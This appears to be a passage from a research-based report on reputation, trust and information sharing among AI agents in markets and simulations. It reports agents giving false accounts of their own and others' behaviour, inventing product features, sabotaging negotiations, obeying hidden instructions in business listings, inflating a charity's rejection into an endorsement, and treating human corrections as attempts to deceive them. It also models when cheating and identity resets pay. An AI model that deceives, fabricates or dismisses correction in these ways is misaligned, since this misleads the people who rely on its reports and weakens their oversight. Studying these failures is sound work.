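But written messages can be false. One Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor who had given nothing, and a Qwen agent condemned one who had given. When donors could also report on their own behaviour, Qwen's agents stopped giving and reported truthfully only 36 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model still gave every time and always reported truthfully.

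### From small games to real trade

In the donation game, a recipient knows immediately whether it has received 5, and every other agent sees its message. Maya, however, can't judge her Portuguese translation, and most future customers may never see her agent's review. The models in these games are also more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Zhu and colleagues tested something somewhat closer to trade, a market of six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying poor quality, and buyers could pay more for a customised product. Public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek's reasoning model, but only from 0 to 13 per cent with GPT-4o mini. With Kimi-K2, the share rose from 26 to 99 per cent, but most buyers still didn't choose the customised product. Sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 a round.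 Real sellers in that position might go back to supplying poor quality or leave the market.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic market from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Language models wrote the product listings and often invented features. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were between 63 and 80 per cent even when the models were instructed to be honest.

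Lowering liars' reputations reduced their sales but barely changed what the models wrote. The models became much more honest only when each drop in a merchant's rating was followed by a short note suggesting that the merchant reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. In a real shop, an owner who noticed the lost sales might take the place of the note by telling the agent to be more honest, but a less scrupulous owner might tell it to lie more carefully.

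Yang and colleagues also found that an ordinary Beta score reduced honest sellers' sales by 4 per cent, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. Their own rule removed this loss by ignoring complaints up to the normal error rate, which Cairn's formula does not do.

Agents may also fail to act on what they know about others. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. A deal needed only four votes, so the honest agents could always have reached one without the saboteur. By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals.

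Agents on Grok 4.1 Fast that received reputation scores and explicit advice on how to use them had an agreement rate up to 23 percentage points higher than agents without scores. Agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately but gained less. The private reasoning of some agents suggests that this was because they expected the saboteur to vote no, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted no themselves. People who deploy agents may therefore have to tell them how to use reputation scores as well as where to find them.

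### One score or several

An agent that translates well may be bad at accounting. *MiniRep* argues that a single overall score is risky because the reliability of language-model agents depends heavily on the task. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each kind of work. Their design also gives more weight to results that were checked more thoroughly, so an expert's review counts for more than an automatic test.

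In a hypothetical example, a customer needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92 per cent, and automatic scanners have checked its ten security audits. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks with a success rate of 88 per cent and 30 security audits with a success rate of 85 per cent, and experts reviewed the audits.

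Under Cairn's formula, an agent's score depends heavily on which records are counted. Without any fading, and leaving out the ten scanned audits, the debugger's overall score is 0.92 and the auditor's is 0.85. If only audits reviewed by experts count, the auditor scores 0.80 and the debugger scores 0.50 with no confidence. The customer should prefer the auditor, even though the debugger has the higher overall score.

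Keeping a separate record for each kind of work leaves less evidence in each one. An agent with ten perfect ratings scores 0.82 overall, but if those ratings are split equally among five kinds of work, each record holds two and scores only 0.60. The agent would also be a newcomer again whenever it took up a new kind of work. Chishti and colleagues suggest letting newcomers start with low-risk jobs, deposit a larger stake or complete demonstration tasks, but they have not tested any part of their design in experiments.

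Cairn calculates an overall score, but an agent can also search for everything with a particular capability, ranked by accuracy or cost. A customer could start from the overall record and rely more on task-specific ratings as they accumulate. How much the overall record should count depends on how similar the jobs are. For example, good translations into Portuguese are probably decent evidence that an agent can translate into Spanish, but almost no evidence that it can do security audits.

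## Disposable identities and fake reviews

Reputation deters bad behavior only if an agent can't discard it. Under Cairn's formula, new agents start with a neutral score, so the owner of a badly rated agent can escape its rating by registering a new one (an identity reset). Easy registration also makes a Sybil attack possible, in which one party poses as several, for example to praise its own agent.

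### Newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Where anyone can freely take a new name, newcomers have to accept worse treatment than established traders. Friedman and Resnick (2001) derived this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between randomly paired players. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing, while a lone cheat gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, and in every round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

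If names are permanent, the others can punish a cheat by cheating it in the next round. The cheat gains 1 at first but then loses 2, because it gets −1 instead of 1. So anyone who will probably still be around for the next round does better by being honest. But if a cheat can come back under a new name and the others trust newcomers, it can get 2 in every round.

Established players can prevent this by cheating newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway before anyone will trust them. Taking a new name then leaves a player 2 worse off, which is more than the player gains by cheating. But this rule also harms honest newcomers. Each meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2, although the established player gets more than it would from meeting another established player. Established agents in a market might therefore have little interest in a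 fairer rule.

A kinder rule is to distrust newcomers only if an established player cheated in the previous round. This works as long as nobody ever makes a mistake, but one malicious player or one mistyped key brings the distrust back. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with even a small rate of mistakes, no stable set of strategies achieves much more cooperation than charging dues does.

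They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies. Someone who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl had deceived the members for months. Afterwards, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers. A new translation agent could face similar suspicion, and might have to do its first jobs at a loss because other agents have cheated and come back under new names.

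### When cheating pays

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli work out when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. In their model, an agent's score and the length of its record determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to it in each period. A better score brings in more business, especially if a long record supports it. More business makes honesty worth more, because the agent earns a fee on everything it handles, but it also makes cheating more tempting, because there is more to steal.

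If the agent thinks only about the current period, cheating beats honest work when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]·v > κR

where:

- θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can steal
- f is the fee it earns for honest work, as a share of that value
- κS is its stake, a deposit that it loses if it cheats, also as a share of that value
- a is what it costs the agent per period to lock up each dollar of the stake instead of investing it
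- κR is the fixed cost of starting again after cheating.

The condition leaves out the cost of doing the job well, which a cheat also saves, so the real temptation is somewhat greater. In the paper's standard example, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, κR is 0.05 and v is at most 1. Without a stake, cheating is more profitable in the short run once v exceeds 0.05/0.64, or about 8 per cent of the maximum business an agent can have.

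An agent that plans ahead also counts the business it would lose by cheating. In a simplified example with invented numbers, customers entrust $100 to an agent each period, and the agent either keeps a 5 per cent fee or steals half. A dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents now, and there are no other costs. Honest work forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = $100. Cheating brings in $50 now plus 0.95 times the value of a new identity, so it is more profitable than honest work if the new identity is worth more than $52.63, or about 53 per cent of the old one.

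Whether it is worth that much depends on how fast the agent can rebuild its business. Suppose the new identity earns nothing for a while and then does as well as the old one. Cheating pays if the wait is 12 periods or less. If the wait is five periods, an agent that cheats every time it has rebuilt its business makes about $189, nearly twice as much as an honest one. Fake reviews from a Sybil attack can shorten the wait and so make an identity reset more profitable.

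### Are the best-reviewed agents the safest?

In the model, an agent with an excellent reputation has too much to lose by stealing only under some conditions. If scores change slowly and there is no stake, this depends on whether θ, the amount the agent can steal from each extra dollar of business, is larger than f/(1 − β), the amount it can earn in fees if that business continues forever, where β is the discount factor.

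In the paper's standard example, the agent can steal 70 cents of each extra dollar. If β is 0.9, the future fees are worth only 60 cents, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation, and a customer who always picks the best-reviewed agent picks the one with the most reason to cheat. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. β is higher for agents whose customers arrive more often, so a busy agent is a safer choice than an equally well-rated agent that gets occasional large orders.

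*Tempting the Agent* also reports numerical solutions of the full model, on a grid of 300 scores by 300 record lengths. Larger stakes and more patient agents generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. In one set of runs, with β at 0.9 and a locking cost of 3 per cent, the stake rose in steps from zero to 30 per cent of the entrusted value. At 30 per cent, cheating was not the best choice at any reputation. The one-period condition would require a stake of about 61 per cent, so the prospect of future business substantially reduces the stake needed to prevent cheating.

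Cheating was generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when a cheat had to start over under a new name than when it could keep its old one. If scores change slowly, one bad rating hardly affects a long record, so a cheat that keeps its name also keeps most of its business. A market that makes new identities expensive therefore also has to make sure that misconduct reduces business under the old identity.

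All these numbers come from assumed values, not market data. The model also assumes that every theft damages the agent's reputation, which is optimistic when customers like Maya can't judge the work.

### What a stake costs honest agents

Adding a stake to the example shows how stakes deter cheating and who pays for them. The agent still handles $100 and earns $5 each period.

| Stake | Locking cost per dollar, each period | Value of honest work | Immediate gain from cheating | Cheating pays if the new identity is worth more than |
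|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 | $50 | 53% of the old one |
| $20 | Nothing | $100 | $30 | 74% |
| $20 | 1 cent | $96 | $30 | 72% |
| $20 | 4 cents | $84 | $30 | 68% |
| $45 | Nothing | $100 | $5 | 100% |
| $45 | 4 cents | $64 | $5 | 97% |

A $45 stake removes nearly all the temptation. But if locking it up costs 4 cents per dollar, an honest agent loses over a third of its earnings. This cost also slightly weakens the deterrent, because an agent that earns less from honest work has less to lose. Paying interest on the stake would reduce both problems.

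Stakes may also lower the quality of honest work. *Tempting the Agent* proves that a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it. Good work attracts more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so growth is worth less to the agent. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents cheating. It leaves open what happens if the stake costs more than the fee brings in. Honest work would then lose money, so the stake could cause cheating.

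### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The ERC-8004 registries are a real example of a market where identities are easy to create, since anyone with a crypto wallet can list an agent or rate someone else's. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the files these records link to, the network fees and the related x402 payments. They counted 173,473 registrations.

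| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
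| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the study checked only whether a valid file listed at least one service. The share of agents that would answer a request may therefore be even lower. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of the agents had no link to a file, and 2.6 per cent of the registration transactions created nearly half of the agents.

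The registries have grown since. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks on 3 August. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that there were more than 550,000 identities by October. These counts are hard to compare. Jin and colleagues found only 40,591 identities on Base, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May, possibly because Jin and colleagues used totals from a public registry service instead of reading the blockchain events themselves.

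### How easy the scores are to fake

The ERC-8004 standard doesn't fix a scale for ratings. Some reviewers on Base entered an agent's revenue in dollars as its rating, and on Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" mix scales of 0–5 and 0–100. A plain average of such numbers means little and is easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the contract would accept it.

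The standard warns against averaging every rating. Limiting ratings to the range 0–100 would stop this attack but not ordinary inflation. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needs only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. That rating would cost the network fee, between 0.27 and 5.5 cents.

There may not be much to steal yet. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but it would hardly motivate a professional fraudster. Some people may create fake ratings in the hope of future rewards, or to make a project look busy. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

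Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that a real job took place. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of the reviewers had sent any payment of the type that x402 uses. The others may have paid in some other way or used a free service.

### How certain is the flagging?

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. A new wallet needs currency to pay network fees, and somebody has to send it. If several reviewers' first funds trace back to the same wallet, the method flags them as one group.

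This is reasonable evidence of a connection, but it can flag innocent people. For example, a cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. The method excludes smart contracts that fund wallets, but its description doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A company that helps its users set up wallets could also make them look coordinated. Nobody has checked the flags against a set of reviewers known to be real or fake, so the error rate is unknown.

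The method can also miss fakes. In one case on Base, a single operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation, but the method skips contract-funded wallets, so it probably didn't flag these. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet separately.

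Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest either. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from the same source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. Most of these gave a score of 70, an unlikely choice for someone promoting an agent. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically lowered its average by 9 points. This looks more like an automated rating service than sellers praising themselves. On Ethereum, by contrast, flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points.

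The figures of 59 to 91 per cent are therefore best read as rough estimates of how many reviewers share a source of money, not of how many are frauds. The lowest figure is also based on only 76 reviewers. But customers have a problem even if there is no fraud, because 20 wallets controlled by one person provide only one person's opinion.

### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is to accept ratings only from customers who can prove they paid. This would exclude nearly all the ratings collected so far, along with any future ratings from people who use free services. Customers would also give up some privacy. Sellers could still fake ratings by paying themselves from a second wallet, which would cost them only the fees.

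Proof of payment doesn't always identify the seller. Of 669 ratings on Base with a traceable x402 payment, 668 pointed to one shared account, which held the money until the job was done. A marketplace would need to record which job each payment was for. It could also charge a commission, which would make both fake and real sales more expensive.

Limits on each reviewer would deal with the crudest abuse, such as the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. A market could count only one rating per customer, but then a regular customer's long experience would count the same as a single purchase. It could also use the median, which an attacker can't fully control without about half of the ratings, much like Cairn's majority limit. But rated agents on Base have only about four ratings each, so getting a majority costs little more than a cent. These limits work only if they apply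 to the person behind the wallets. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by where their money comes from, but this could make strangers who use the same exchange share one vote.

Stakes and entry fees make each new identity more expensive. An entry fee lets customers trust newcomers immediately, as Friedman and Resnick point out, but it excludes people who expect to earn little. In the illustration, if customers trusted a new identity as much as an old one, the fee would have to be about $47 to make cheating unprofitable, which is more than nine periods' income for an honest agent. A stake is easier on honest agents because they can get it back, but somebody has to decide who cheated. For a disputed translation, that decision could cost more than the job, and an honest agent would lose its stake if the decision were wrong.

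Verifying the person or company behind each agent would address the cause of the problem, because a new agent would carry its owner's existing record. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version that preserves some privacy, in which an authority checks each person once and issues them one permanent pseudonym for each community, with no visible link to their real name. People could no longer shed a bad record by changing names, and newcomers wouldn't have to accept worse treatment while they earned trust.

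The drawbacks are that everyone must rely on the authority and that people can't get a fresh start after an honest failure. Owners might also rent out their pseudonyms or set up new companies to get more. Even so, this seems the most promising remedy for expensive or risky work, where checking the owner costs little compared with the possible loss. It is probably not worth the trouble for a purchase of a few cents.

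AgentValve, the protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose, limits how much money dishonest agents can take, without trying to work out which reviews are honest. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed amount, and a payment goes through only if chains of this trust connect the buyer to the seller and can together cover the full sum. The protocol reserves that much trust along the chains until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases it and adds direct trust between the buyer and seller, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

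Suppose two links, each with a $10 limit, connect honest agents to a group of cheats. At any moment, the cheats can have at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk, however many identities they create. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. A system that added up everyone's ratings would have allowed 10,000 times as much. The tests mainly confirm a mathematical proof, which is more important because it doesn't depend on detecting the fakes.

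AgentValve also blocks many ordinary payments. On a network of 1,055 members built from real Ethereum transactions, even the most generous settings allowed only half of 100 sample payments, none larger than about $12. Nearly all payments went through on artificial networks with many more links, so the protocol might work much better in a mature market. At Ethereum's prices, it also adds 4 to 21 cents to a typical payment. The average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues measured was 5.5 cents, though this was on Base, where fees are lower.

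Newcomers still pay dues under AgentValve. A seller without connections can get its first trust from one of several "roots", members whom everyone has to assume are honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust it receives. If Maya's translator were new, it would have to pay $45 before accepting her $45 order, but it could reuse that trust for later customers.

The limit also caps only the money at risk at one moment, not total losses over time. If Maya doesn't notice the bad translation before the feedback deadline, the translator gets its full limit back and can do the same to another guesthouse. If her agent has already left good feedback, the translator's limit goes up by $45.

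## What agents gain from networks, and how shared information goes wrong

Fake reviews and disposable identities make unknown agents risky to deal with, so people need a good reason to let their own agents deal with them. One is that agents can find trading partners and bargain far more cheaply than people can. Another is that an agent in a network can use what others have already learned.

### Cheaper search and bargaining

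Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find sellers, compare prices, agree on terms and check that the seller delivers. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. In 1937, Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist. If hiring a stranger for every job is expensive, a company may do better to keep its own staff. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents could do tasks like finding sellers and agreeing on terms very cheaply. They expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

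An invented example shows how much cheap search could save. Maya needs a plumber for her guesthouse, and quotes are spread evenly between $100 and $200. If she gets n quotes and takes the lowest, she will pay 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars on average. Getting each quote by phone takes $10 worth of her time, but an agent can get one for 10 cents.

| Quotes | Average lowest price | Total cost if Maya calls | Total cost if her agent asks |
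|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $160 | $150 |
| 2 | $133 | $153 | $134 |
| 3 | $125 | $155 | $125 |
| 31 | $103 | $413 | $106 |

Maya should stop after two calls, because a third call would save her only about $8. Her agent should keep going until it has 31 quotes, which cuts the total cost by almost a third.

Agents can also bargain with many sellers at once, and for longer than a person would. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead. Agents might make better matching methods practical. Some methods guarantee that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, but they require everyone to rank all their options. Few people have the patience for that, but an agent could work out much of the ranking from what its user says and does.

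However, Maya's saving depends on what other customers do. If they all ask 31 plumbers instead of two, each plumber gets about fifteen times as many enquiries for the same number of jobs. Plumbers who have to see the pipes before they can give a price will start to charge for quotes or stop answering. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where AI-written applications that take little effort to produce can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find.

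Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had predicted that it would remove them. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the overall effect of agents on people's welfare as an open question.

### Microsoft's simulated market

Agents can do much of this searching on ordinary websites, without a network. Talking to the seller's agent becomes useful when the buyer needs to know something the website doesn't mention. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to test how well agents handle such conversations. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and contractors in another.

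Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, send them questions and pay for an offer. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, if a customer wants live music and a dish that usually costs $11, an order that provides both is worth $22, so the customer gains $13 by paying $9 for it. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the $9.

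With an ordinary keyword search, agents on the commercial models did better than a customer who chose the cheapest business with the right menu but knew nothing about the extra features. When the search returned the three best matches, agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So the agents learned useful things by asking. But some of this benefit comes from the design of the simulation, because agents wouldn't have needed to ask about live music if the restaurant had listed it on its website.

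When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this didn't improve its choices.

All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though in the least biased case agents took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent, a ratio of about 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some settings.

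This bias could cancel the benefit of easy search. If the plumbers who reply fastest are no cheaper than the rest, an agent that asks 31 plumbers and accepts the first quote pays $150 on average, the same as if it had asked only one. Businesses would also have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their work. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding back all offers until a deadline.

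The models are from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Some of the weaker models also fell for fake awards and hidden instructions in business descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. The market had no ratings or repeat customers, so the results don't show whether a reputation system would have helped.

### What a shared forum added

The other benefit of a network is that agents don't each have to learn everything from scratch. Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 software projects looks like strong evidence of this benefit. The 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Independent agents on the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million. Agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw with the forum and 310,000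 without it.

But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the agents with the forum could look anywhere. Roughly half of the 266 flaws they found were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two groups' token use per flaw comparable within the core. The agents with the forum may still have had a modest advantage there, because even if they used all 27 million tokens to search the core, that is about 200,000 tokens per core flaw.

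The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sharing information from that of being free to choose where to search. A fairer test would have let 45 agents search anywhere, but without a forum.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. That description is a little generous to the independent agents, which found 21 flaws but only nine that the agents with the forum had missed. The agents with the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to become more valuable.

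Sharing was also easy in this test, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic had other groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together, which required them to combine their code. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted, and even its games were bad.

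All these agents worked for Anthropic. Rival companies would have less reason to share what their agents discovered.

### Records that nobody reads

Even agents that are willing to share don't always use what others have written. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested how much written records matter. Twenty agents started on a grid where they had to find food, could have offspring and died after at most 100 steps. They could leave notes that outlived them, such as maps of food or plans for sharing it. In one version of the world, agents could write notes but never see any.

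When agents couldn't read notes, groups showed the fewest signs of collective memory and division of labour, and agents were less generous and more aggressive. In the standard version, agents built on earlier notes in chains that reached an average maximum length of 175. The changes in behaviour are more informative than the failure to build on notes, which is expected when agents can't see them.

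However, populations survived longer when agents could not read the notes, lasting an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the standard version. The researchers suggest that reading the notes distracted the agents. Each version was run only five times, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Notes mostly stayed within the community where they were written. On average, 41 per cent of agents in that community read a given note, compared with 6 per cent outside it. This gap results partly from the method, because the researchers identified communities by which agents met and exchanged notes. Some notes were false. One agent wrote that food was scarce in the south so that others would leave it alone there.

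AI Village, a long-running project of the research group AI Digest, has the same problem in a more realistic setting. Its agents, now 27, have their own computers and a group chat, and spend weeks at a time on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how they write guides for new agents but don't point new agents to them, and record lessons that they later have to learn again. The agents can now search the Village's history, but they still don't use it much.

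### Facts that only one agent knows

Sometimes a crucial fact never reaches the record because the only agent that knows it doesn't mention it or doesn't press the point. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining facts that individual members hold.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. One agent also knows that the water level in the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know some of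 the facts about a fire on the way to East Town. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can tell that from its own information.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar choices between two options, such as two job candidates. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the misleading shared facts had a strong effect. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

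Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models from four companies. Groups were right 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for single agents with all the facts. People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, accuracy after discussion was 39 per cent in human groups and 23 per cent in groups of GPT-4.1 agents. With all the facts from the start, accuracy was 60 per cent for people and 73 per cent for the agents.

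Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Each group size above four had only five tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a bigger network will be more accurate.

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 4 to 93 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Just telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, and they reached 47 per cent accuracy on three tasks.

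Thousands of agents can't post everything they know, and much of it would be confidential anyway. But a less drastic change also worked well. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence before voting. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 73 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, went further and had software run the discussion. After each message, the software estimated how much the agents disagreed and whether they were repeating themselves. It then chose who should speak next and what to ask them for, such as a fact nobody had mentioned yet. When the software used a simple set of rules, average accuracy across 12 models was 83 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order and 70 per cent when they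 had all the facts but no discussion. The method takes a lot of computation because the software tries out several next messages before choosing one.

Someone also needs the authority to run the discussion, which is easy to arrange inside one company but harder when the agents belong to several. In all these experiments, every agent had the goal of helping the group find the right answer. But a supplier's agent may withhold news of a delay because its owner would lose the order.

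### When a source lies

Agents can also believe too much of what they are told. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts' reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the liar's reports eventually contradicted the others'.

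Averaging the reports is risky. If two honest scouts say a road takes 30 minutes and the liar says 90, the average is 50, so the agent will wrongly choose another road that takes 40. An agent that remembers who has been wrong before can ignore the liar and take the faster road.

As the scout lied more often, the share of correct route choices fell to 62 per cent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better. Real liars would probably be harder to catch, because they can tell the truth until lying benefits them, and several can agree on the same story.

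### How a rejection became an endorsement

False records can also arise without anyone meaning to deceive. Agents in AI Village save notes to a memory file after every 40 actions and shorten the file when it gets too long. They tend to keep the conclusions but often drop the doubts and reasons behind them. Suppose each shortening has a 20 per cent chance of dropping the word "unconfirmed" from a note. After five shortenings, the word has only a 33 per cent chance of still being there, and any agent that reads the note without it will take the claim as settled.

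In the Village's best-known case, agents built a website to help people check which benefits they could get. They emailed charities about it, and only Heifer International, which works on poverty, replied. It declined in separate emails to two agents. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that one of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".

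The other, Claude Opus 4.1, had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file then contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but the agent didn't notice that they conflicted. Over dozens of emails, its description of the tool grew into "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". According to Kozobarich, agents eventually wrote that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. This did little harm, partly because the agents had made up most of the addresses they wrote to.

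Shared memory was probably only part of the cause. When the same agents later promoted a puzzle game, within five to ten messages they were inventing teachers who used it in class, even though no misread email had prompted them. Tekofsky found no sign in their reasoning that they intended to lie. The models apparently exaggerate when they try to persuade someone, and a shared memory lets other agents repeat the exaggeration as fact. These were 2025 models, and the few emails Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were accurate.

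A false record can also persist after people correct it. On another occasion, Village agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. Their logs were real, but they were evidence only of the search. When humans told the agents that the document didn't exist, they treated this as an attempt to deceive them, and the Village's written history later described the episode as a formative moment.

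### Why more or less trust isn't enough

Making agents more suspicious could help them reject false claims, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows about the dam. Suppose an agent often hears one source contradict three others, and the lone source is honest in half of these cases and lying in the other half. If the agent can't tell these cases apart, believing the lone source more or less often doesn't help.

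| Agent's rule | Correct when the lone source is honest | Correct when it lies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it 20% of the time | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Believe it 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Use a test that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If most lone sources were liars, the agent would do better to believe none of them, but it would then miss every true warning.

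Dissent can also help or harm a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent with GPT-4.1 but fell from 89 to 31 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents in AI Village rejected a true correction about the imaginary document, but believed a false denial in a game with secret saboteurs. One agent admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another produced the logs, yet several agents began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the admission apologised.

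Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so an agent can be hard to fool and still listen to a dissenter. To do both, it has to judge each claim by who makes it and what supports it.

People have institutions that help with this. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain but protect a lone witness from being ignored. Markets let someone profit from knowing what others don't, while reputation discourages lying. In peer review, an editor can weigh one reviewer's objection against the author's claims without counting votes.

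A record of past accuracy would have exposed the lying scout. It would do less for an agent that has just joined and is the only one that knows about the dam, because that agent has no record yet. The others would have to check the claim, for example by contacting the dam's operator. In the Heifer case, a link from each claim to the original email would have let any agent see that the charity had said no.

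Checking takes effort too. When Village agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they relied on official donation links and public receipts that donors could check themselves. According to Kozobarich, the agents put more work into building and promoting these checks than into reaching potential donors.

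## How attacks and false accusations spread between agents

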